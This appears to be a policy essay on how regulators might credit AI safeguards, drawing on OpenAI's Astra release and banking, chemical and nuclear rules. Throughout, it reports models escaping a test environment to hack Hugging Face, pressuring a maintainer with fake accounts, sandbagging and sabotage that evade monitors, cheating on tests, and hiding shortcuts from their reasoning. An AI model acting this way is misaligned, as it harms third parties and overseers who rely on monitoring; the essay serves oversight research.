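In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based". Such rules would presumably also set a model's tier without counting its safeguards. OpenAI also supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Either of these two bills could make it easier to verify whether safeguards deserve credit.

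### How safeguards decide a release

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Developers also say they will test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. In effect, they measure the hazard first and then assess whether the protection is good enough.

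OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two capability thresholds. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities, and it slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged that the safeguards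 were now good enough, and it released the model two days later.

Astra remained in the Critical tier after the safeguards were added. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability in the version meant for vetted security experts, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary one. The safeguards did change what OpenAI could do with a Critical model, which benefited the company far more than a lower reporting burden would have.

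### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the first two results below before the release and the third on release day, in its *Safety overview* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests disguised to get past its training ("jailbreaks") | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a hard hacking task | 56% | No attempts |
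| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

In the first result, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But someone who tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would get through at least once about 59% of the time if the attempts were independent. OpenAI therefore relies on further safeguards. Filters called classifiers check what the model lets through. The model refuses more requests from suspicious accounts, and only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

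The second test was based on an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. Even 29 tests without an attempt would support only a claim that Astra makes one less than one time in ten, by the calculation used for software.

OpenAI also reported evidence against its own safeguards. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations and sometimes commit sabotage without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks fewer safety rules than Sol overall. But monitoring is supposed to catch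 what training misses, and it had become less dependable in the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

A safeguard also has to be switched on. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model. The scrubber at Bhopal was on standby for a different reason, but in both cases testing the equipment would have revealed little about the protection actually in place.

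OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, so a company that could skip it without consequences would save a lot of money.

### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains which safeguards the company relies on at each stage of a model's life. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet depend on *alignment*, a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, as the only protection against harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code. Isolation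 then offers much less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also looks for misuse across accounts.

The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Giving credit this way is sensible because a safeguard can reduce risk a lot in one setting and little in another. Nuclear regulators similarly want evidence that a pump works in accident conditions.

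An incident on 20 September gave some evidence of how well the monitoring works. A model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the system gives that order automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

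OpenAI wants to put such evidence into *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Operators of upper-tier chemical sites make similar arguments in their safety reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways.

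### Who checks

Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. So the people who decide how much the safeguards count also run the company that profits from the release. They can also change the framework. On 18 August, while Astra was on hold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. The reason may well be good, but a bank waiting for a loan to qualify can't rewrite the Basel haircuts.

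Outsiders have a growing role. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before release, and in November 2026 it announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors work on site, which should let them see more than testing a finished product would, but their access depends on OpenAI's consent. The US government had even less of a formal role in the Astra decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay "voluntarily".

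| Rule | What safeguards change | Who judges them | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | How a provider meets its duty to reduce risk | The provider, supervised by the Commission | Model evaluations and risk assessments |
| EU Code, "similarly safe" models | Indirectly, whether the provider needs outside evaluation and public summaries | The provider, which must demonstrate the similarity | Benchmarks and likeness to a compliant model |
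| California SB 53 | How a developer carries out its published framework | The developer, with enforcement by the state | The developer's own assessments |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Whether it may develop or release a model | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by its board | Internal tests and some outside testing |

The last row of the table contains the most valuable credit, and the regulator has the least say over it. OpenAI itself wrote the conditions under which it released its most dangerous model, whereas supervisors write the conditions a bank must meet to hold less capital against a collateralised loan. OpenAI's published tests are good evidence that Astra's safeguards are better than Sol's, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, because OpenAI has not said what failure rate would have been too high.

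## Where does the comparison between physical protections and AI safeguards break down?

OpenAI has not set an acceptable failure rate for Astra's safeguards, and a regulator who tried to set one would face problems that dikes and pumps rarely raise. Seven differences between physical protections and AI safeguards matter for regulatory credit. Most have a close parallel in banking, chemical safety or nuclear power. Only the last, that a model may recognise that it is being tested, has no good counterpart in those fields.

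### Attackers look for the input that fails

Unlike corrosion in a tank, criminal misuse of a model involves people who study the safeguards and keep trying to get past them. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000. Someone who finds a request it misses can send the same one again, and for that person the filter now fails nearly every time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got past the safeguards of every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Safeguards are getting harder to bypass, though. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time testers needed rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

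In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to defeat those of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, whereas the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

Both figures measure effort instead of frequency, and nuclear regulators do something similar for sabotage. American nuclear plants must be able to repel an armed attack of a specified strength, and the NRC tests their guards with mock assaults. It does not need to estimate how often attacks will happen. An AI regulator could also specify an attacker, such as one person with $10,000 and a month to work. The test result would go out of date faster than that of a guard exercise, because an attack method that cost $50,000 to discover may cost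 almost nothing to repeat.

### One weakness can spread to every user

Suppose 1,000 chemical sites each have a scrubber with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten scrubbers fail each year, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 companies rely on the same AI filter, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a way past it. The average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 companies' filters fail at once, about once a century. A haircut based on the average would be the same in both cases.

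Physical industries have shared weaknesses too, such as the alloy that cracked at the V.C. Summer reactor. But those cracks grew over years, so inspectors had time to look for them at other plants, whereas a piece of text that exploits a weakness in a model can reach every user of that model in an afternoon.

A repair can reach every customer just as fast. Plant owners had to inspect and mend their welds one at a time, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the filter for all its customers on the same day. The damage from a shared weakness therefore depends mainly on how soon the developer learns of it.

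### Layers may share a blind spot

Developers layer several safeguards because each is imperfect, an approach called defence in depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, finds that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can give much better protection. The group's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, had warned that defence in depth was unlikely to be enough on its own.

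Layered protections help most when they fail for different reasons, but AI developers often build theirs from the same kind of technology. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced model to check another's actions and written reasoning.

An incident in July 2026 shows how both could make the same mistake. UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No real-world harm followed. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

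Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether the maintainer was real. Every model they report on gave some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. A monitor built on any of these models might accept the same excuse. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

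Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in 1,000, and its monitor misses 5% of such actions in tests. Together they should let through one in 20,000. But if half the harmful actions come with a plausible excuse, and the monitor misses 80% of those, it misses

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5%

of the total, and about one task in 2,350 goes wrong unnoticed.

Shared failures are a familiar problem in the older regimes. Students at two universities made the same programming mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and one contractor undermined both protections at Buncefield. The designers of Sizewell B addressed the problem by using a different technology for the backup. AI developers can do the same, for example by cutting a model off from the internet, which does not depend on another model's judgement. But they lack the data to estimate shared failures. Norwegian researchers could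 use maintenance records, and nobody has a comparable record for models and their monitors.

Such a record might also become outdated quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### An update can remove the protection

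A company needs an excavator to remove a dike, but it can turn off an AI filter by changing a setting. In AISI's test, for example, Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Evaluators usually leave such safeguards off to find out what the model can do. The nine runs are therefore evidence about the hazard but don't show whether the safeguards would have worked.

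The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't restore them. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even excellent safeguards on a closed model may keep a given hacking ability from the public for only about half a year.

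Physical safeguards can also fail or be taken out of service. The dike at Buncefield leaked, and the company at Bhopal had taken its scrubber out of service. The main difference is that an inspector can see a gap in a dike, while a weakened AI filter looks the same from outside. However, a computer can record exactly which version of a filter was running at any moment, if the developer sets it up to do so.

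### Haircuts without prices or a loss record

The Basel Committee can base a bond's haircut on how far prices of similar bonds have moved in the past. AI filters have no such price history, and UK AISI has been testing advanced models only since November 2023. Losses are poorly recorded as well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic data on how common or severe harms are, even well-documented ones such as AI-assisted fraud.

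The models also change faster than records can accumulate. In one set of simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, so an average of the two rates would be inaccurate for both models.

FAR.AI's figures come closest to a price, but they measure the cost of defeating a safeguard, not the harm that follows. A bank's haircut, by contrast, has to reflect how much money the bank could lose.

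Nuclear regulators have never had a long record of the accidents they fear most either. They based their estimates on the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. They could not infer the cost of an accident from the industry's insurance. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the American nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it could buy. The cap reflected what insurers would cover, which may be far less than an accident would cost.

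A lack of prices rules out finely graded haircuts for AI safeguards, but a regulator could still choose a few round, cautious ones. Even banking rules contain numbers without much data behind them, such as the 60% limit for credit derivatives that leave out restructuring.

### Harm without an agreed unit

Bank supervisors measure in capital, nuclear regulators in radiation dose, and the EPA in distance. AI models could contribute to fraud, power cuts or an epidemic, and no single scale covers all three.

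*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to supply one for misuse. It starts with a model that could give real help to a criminal without safeguards. The developer turns vague labels from its safety framework, such as "high" risk, into a numerical threshold for expected harm, then uses tests of the safeguards to argue that the expected harm is below the threshold.

Suppose 100 people a year would try to use a model for a certain crime, 2% of them would succeed if it had no safeguards, and each success would cost $10 million. The expected harm is 100 × 2% × $10 million = $20 million a year. Safeguards that stop 90% of the successes reduce this to $2 million, which is acceptable if the threshold is $5 million. But if 300 people try, the expected harm with safeguards is $6 million and the model fails the threshold, even though the safeguards are as good as before.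 A developer knows less about how many people will try than about the other inputs.

Chemical regulators don't need a single unit of harm. Under the Seveso rules, a company adds up health, physical and environmental hazards separately, so it never has to weigh environmental damage against injuries to people. AI regulators could also keep separate scales for fraud, hacking and biology. Measurement would still be difficult for harms that nobody has yet agreed how to describe, above all a model acting outside human control. AISI's exercises score how far a model goes towards an attack, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure the damage.

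### The model may recognise the test

Every kind of verification in the older regimes depends on a safeguard working the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI found in July 2026 that all five leading models it examined cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

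After the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them with the developers' cyber filters off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
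| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but AISI's researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Astra's result may instead overstate its danger. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that the simulated results were fabricated, so it might have attacked less on the real internet. In OpenAI's own test, however, which used a different set-up, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems.

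What a model says about the harm an action would do is not a reliable guide to whether it will take that action. The researchers edited the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person. As they added more, the model more often said, when questioned, that an attack would do real harm. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16, it attacked every time. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

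A small experiment suggests how much recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling them the task was part of a behavioural test cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold generally, an evaluator whose test was that easy to recognise could underestimate cheating nearly fivefold.

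A regulator could apply a haircut for evaluation awareness if developers published the size of its effect. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

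Training can also make a measurement unreliable even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The results appear in the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). References to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The run was small and did not feed into any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning,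 the references stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

The EPA feared the same effect in companies, which might have hidden releases if precautionary evacuations had counted against them. Nuclear plants offer another partial parallel, because staff sometimes lubricated or exercised a valve just before testing it. The result overstated how well the valve would work after months of standing idle, and the NRC warned plants against the practice. In both cases the problem is the behaviour of people around the safeguard, and a regulator can question them, make surprise visits or fine the company. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may respond to a test in a way that nobody at the company intended or knows about.

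The comparison breaks down most seriously if a model can distinguish tests from real use, because more testing does not fix that problem. In that case, 3 million clean tests are no better than 3,000 as evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

### What favours AI safeguards

Some of these differences seem smaller in banking, because banks and their borrowers also look for weak points in the rules, as banks did when they bought AIG's swaps for capital relief. Supervisors have still kept giving credit for collateral and guarantees, and have changed the rules when firms learned to exploit them.

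AI safeguards are also much easier to test than most physical ones. If each test of a filter takes ten seconds, 100 computers can run 30,000 tests in 50 minutes and repeat them after every update. An operator can't break the main coolant pipe of a working reactor to test the emergency cooling.

AI developers can search their logs for past incidents, but a chemical company has no comparable way to check a dike or re-examine every hour of its scrubbers' operation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude, the company's own model, then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

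An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The reviewer in the larger search was also a model related to those it reviewed, so it may have shared their blind spots. Continuous checking is an advantage, but it works best when some checks don't rely on a model similar to the ones being checked.

Logs can also help stop an incident in progress. UK AISI added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming its riskiest tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

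### What scholars conclude about the nuclear analogy

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of the four is specifically about credit for safeguards.

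The works she reviewed repeatedly list the same obstacles to copying nuclear institutions. Software is intangible and hard to monitor, AI develops quickly, private companies lead the work, and governments lack the agreement about risks that they had after Hiroshima. Many of the works therefore reject copying the International Atomic Energy Agency directly. Some propose controlling computer chips as governments control uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a published model has no nuclear equivalent.

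Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. It gives researchers precise concepts, helps them learn from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. She found the literature on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks if regulators adapt them. But she also describes this literature as a relatively new category, and it consists largely of proposals that no regulator has yet tried.

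Kierans and colleagues accept the critics' point that weapons involve centralised control and clear physical limits that AI does not have, so they compare AI with civilian power stations instead. They also describe a disagreement about how much to borrow from other industries. Some writers think existing controls from dangerous industries would need only minor changes. Others have found that hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices reveals problems in machine learning, provided monitoring continues after release. A third group would match each tool to the harm it handles best, for example by using finance-style rules for deliberate misuse.

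The third approach looks the most promising for regulatory credit. Banking supervisors have the most experience with firms that choose a protection because of how the rules treat it, and nuclear regulators have the most experience with safeguards that fail together. But neither has had to assess a protection that can change its behavior in response to being assessed.

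## What would eligibility, verification and haircut rules for AI safeguards look like?

A regulator could build most of a credit rule for AI safeguards from rules that already apply to banks, chemical plants and reactors, and published proposals could help with the rest. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI companies.

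The table combines these parts into one hypothetical rule. The second column gives the existing rule or the proposal behind each part. The third column is illustrative, and no AI regulator has adopted its figures.

| Part of the rule | Source | Illustrative version for AI | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat | Existing: layer of protection analysis. Proposal: AISI | Stops an amateur with less than $30,000 from getting help with one kind of crime | Good |
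| No removal at will | Existing: Basel rules on guarantees | Two people must approve switching it off and tell the regulator within a day | Good for hosted models, useless once the weights are public |
| Independence | Existing: Basel correlation condition, layer of protection analysis | Testers measure how often safeguards fail together | Uncertain, as data are scarce |
| Works during the triggering event | Existing: EPA rule on dikes, NRC rules on pumps | Testers stage the attack or overload | Good for misuse, weaker if the model recognises tests |
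| Outside testing | Existing: NRC peer review. Proposal: Brundage and colleagues | An audit lasting months, with access to internal records | Fair, as qualified assessors are few |
| Retest after a change | Existing: Seveso rule on explosives packaging. Proposal: Brundage and colleagues | Full test for each new version of the model or filter | Good, as tests are cheap to repeat |
| Expiry date | Existing: Basel revaluation. Proposal: Brundage and colleagues | Six months | Good |
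| Suspension during an outage | Existing: NRC repair deadlines | After one hour for hacking, three days for slower threats | Good, as logs can show outages |
| Confidence bound | Existing: statistical testing of software | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Good only if the test attacks are realistic |
| Allowance for shared failures | Existing: beta factor | 10%, or the measured share if higher | Fair |
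| Penalty for a poor record | Existing: Basel rule on margin disputes | A third serious bypass in six months doubles the assumed miss rate | Good |
| Cap | Existing: IEC 61511 | Tenfold for each type of safeguard | Good |
| Floor | Existing: Basel 20% floor | 5% of the requirement without safeguards | Good |

### Which safeguards would qualify

Credit has to be limited to a specific threat and a specific type of attacker. A filter that catches requests about pathogens does nothing to stop a model from breaking out of a test environment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A filter credited against novices would get no credit against a government's hackers until it passed a harder test.

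The condition on removal needs some adapting, because a developer can always switch off its own filter, whereas a bank's guarantor can't withdraw a qualifying guarantee. The rule can at least make switching the filter off slow and visible, and deter it by ending the credit at the same moment. Users must have no way to remove the safeguard, so filters around a model with published weights would earn no credit.

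Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested it on 1,119 written examples of actions an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A good safeguard would block 560 of them. Yang compared a list of 174 rules for flagging suspicious patterns in the text with four language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
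|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two judges implies that about 46% of their misses had a shared cause, far above the 10% that engineers might assume for pumps. Some of these shared misses probably involved actions that are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang could not determine how many, but a regulator doesn't need to know because the joint miss rate is the same either way.

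The two judges in the table came from one company, but buying the second from a competitor would probably not have helped much. Yang found no advantage in mixing suppliers among pairs with reliable records of which model had answered. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for software. Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs written by different AI models and got less than half the gain in reliability they would have had if the programs failed independently. A regulator should require a different method of protection, because another supplier's model may have the same weaknesses.

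A safeguard that uses a different method also has to work well. The pattern rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in unfamiliar examples, which were mostly about cloud computing and similar systems. Those examples weren't designed to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write actions that avoid them.

The last condition is that the safeguard still works in the event it is meant to guard against. A filter that lets requests through unchecked when its servers are overloaded would not meet this condition, because an attacker can cause the overload. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would get no credit against a model that hides its plans, though it might get some against one that makes careless mistakes.

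### How assessors would verify the claim

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
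| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-year and the two highest levels perhaps in 2027, if companies and governments invested enough. They recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

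Level 2 looks like the minimum for credit because it is the first level at which auditors confirm that they are testing the model customers use. Yang's experiment shows how easily a tester can get this wrong. A different model version from the one requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches of examples. In 36 of those, the only sign was a single field in the record of each call.

The regulator must also define a miss. One of Yang's judges often answered "review", which refers the decision to a human. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch, but 9.8% if it doesn't. A sensible rule would count a referral as a catch only if the company showed that someone was on duty to handle it and that the action waited until that person had decided.

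Assessors should test the safeguards together as well as separately. Yang added a set of cloud-computing patterns to the rule list, which cut the share of dangerous actions the list missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the combined safeguards let through no fewer dangerous actions, because the AI judges already caught all the new catches that mattered. Scoring the rule list alone would have given a company credit for a change that added no protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examined seven safeguards and could not show that any pair failed independently. They also found that estimates based on separate tests understated how much got through the full set.

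After the first test, the credit has to be reassessed whenever the system changes. A new instruction to the model, a relaxed filter setting or access to another tool can invalidate an audit even if the model itself stays the same. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse or drop a level when one of them changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count. Until there is, the cautious course is to count every new version and use automated tests to keep the cost down.

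*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company building products on someone else's model cannot freeze the version that an assessor approved, because the supplier may update the model without notice. Under a credit rule, such a company would need a contract that guarantees notice of updates, much as a bank needs an enforceable claim on its guarantor.

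How long a safeguard may be out of service should depend on the threat. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives the developer a month to respond once the developer's estimated risk starts approaching the limit. In a simulation with example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit after someone published a technique that defeated all the safeguards, because amateurs needed a long time to carry out the crime. A month would be far too long for hacking, which can take days or less.

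### Two filters that seem 2,500 times safer

Suppose an outside team makes 500 attempts to get dangerous help past a filter, and 10 succeed. The measured miss rate is 2%. A second filter gets the same result. If the two fail independently, both miss

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

of attempts, or 1 in 2,500.

The first deduction allows for luck in the test. If the true miss rate were 3.4%, a test of 500 attempts would still produce 10 misses or fewer about 5% of the time, so 3.4% is the 95% upper bound. The second deduction allows for shared failures. If a tenth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, both filters miss

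0.1 × 0.034 + (0.9 × 0.034)² = 0.0043

of attempts, or about 1 in 230.

| Assumption | Apparent reduction in successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Measured rate, independent filters | 2,500-fold |
| Upper bound, independent filters | About 870-fold |
| Upper bound, a tenth of misses shared | About 230-fold |
| Upper bound, 46% of misses shared, as with Yang's judges | About 60-fold |
| Cap for one type of safeguard | 10-fold |

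The cap determines the result on every line. One filter alone would reach it, because a miss rate of 3.4% is a 29-fold reduction, so the second filter earns no extra credit. The developer could earn more only by adding another type of safeguard, such as account checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the related argument that, in research, a technique that fails in different ways from the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same ways.

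The second filter is still useful as a spare. Suppose the rule doubles the assumed miss rate for every three months since the last test, to account for attackers learning. After six months, one filter's assumed miss rate would be 13.6%, and its credit would fall to about sevenfold. If the two filters share a tenth of their misses, the pair would still miss only about 1 in 35 attempts and keep the full tenfold credit. A second filter also lets the developer repair the first without losing credit, as a third pump does in a reactor.

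The EU's Code of Practice already requires something like a haircut. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later changes in the model, weaknesses in the tests, and the possibility that someone gets around safeguards or turns them off. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and developers' own frameworks often leave it out.

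The most important assumption behind all these figures is that the 500 attempts resemble real attacks. If criminals had better methods and got past both filters in three attempts out of ten, the true reduction would be about threefold, and even the capped credit would be three times too generous. An assessor also learns much less from 500 variations of one trick than from 500 different tricks. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard that stopped nearly all attacks of one kind let through many more of another. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitors misleading.

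The calculation also treats each attempt separately, although attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 230 chance of getting past both filters, someone who makes 230 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer reliably bans that person after five attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Account bans could therefore matter more than a third filter, provided banned users can't open new accounts.

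### Measuring the attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* deals with persistence by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer pays skilled testers to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests and records the time they spend. A separate team works out how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the total. The testers must not own shares in the company, and their pay depends on obtaining the answers.

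Suppose a crime requires 40 answers from an AI model, and an amateur could use two a day. With an unguarded model, the work takes 20 days. If safeguards add a day and a half to each answer, it takes 20 + 60 = 80 days. If half of would-be criminals would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 80, the safeguards cut the number who finish the work by a factor of five. The full calculation also subtracts the harm that would happen without the model, so the developer is responsible only for the harm its model adds.

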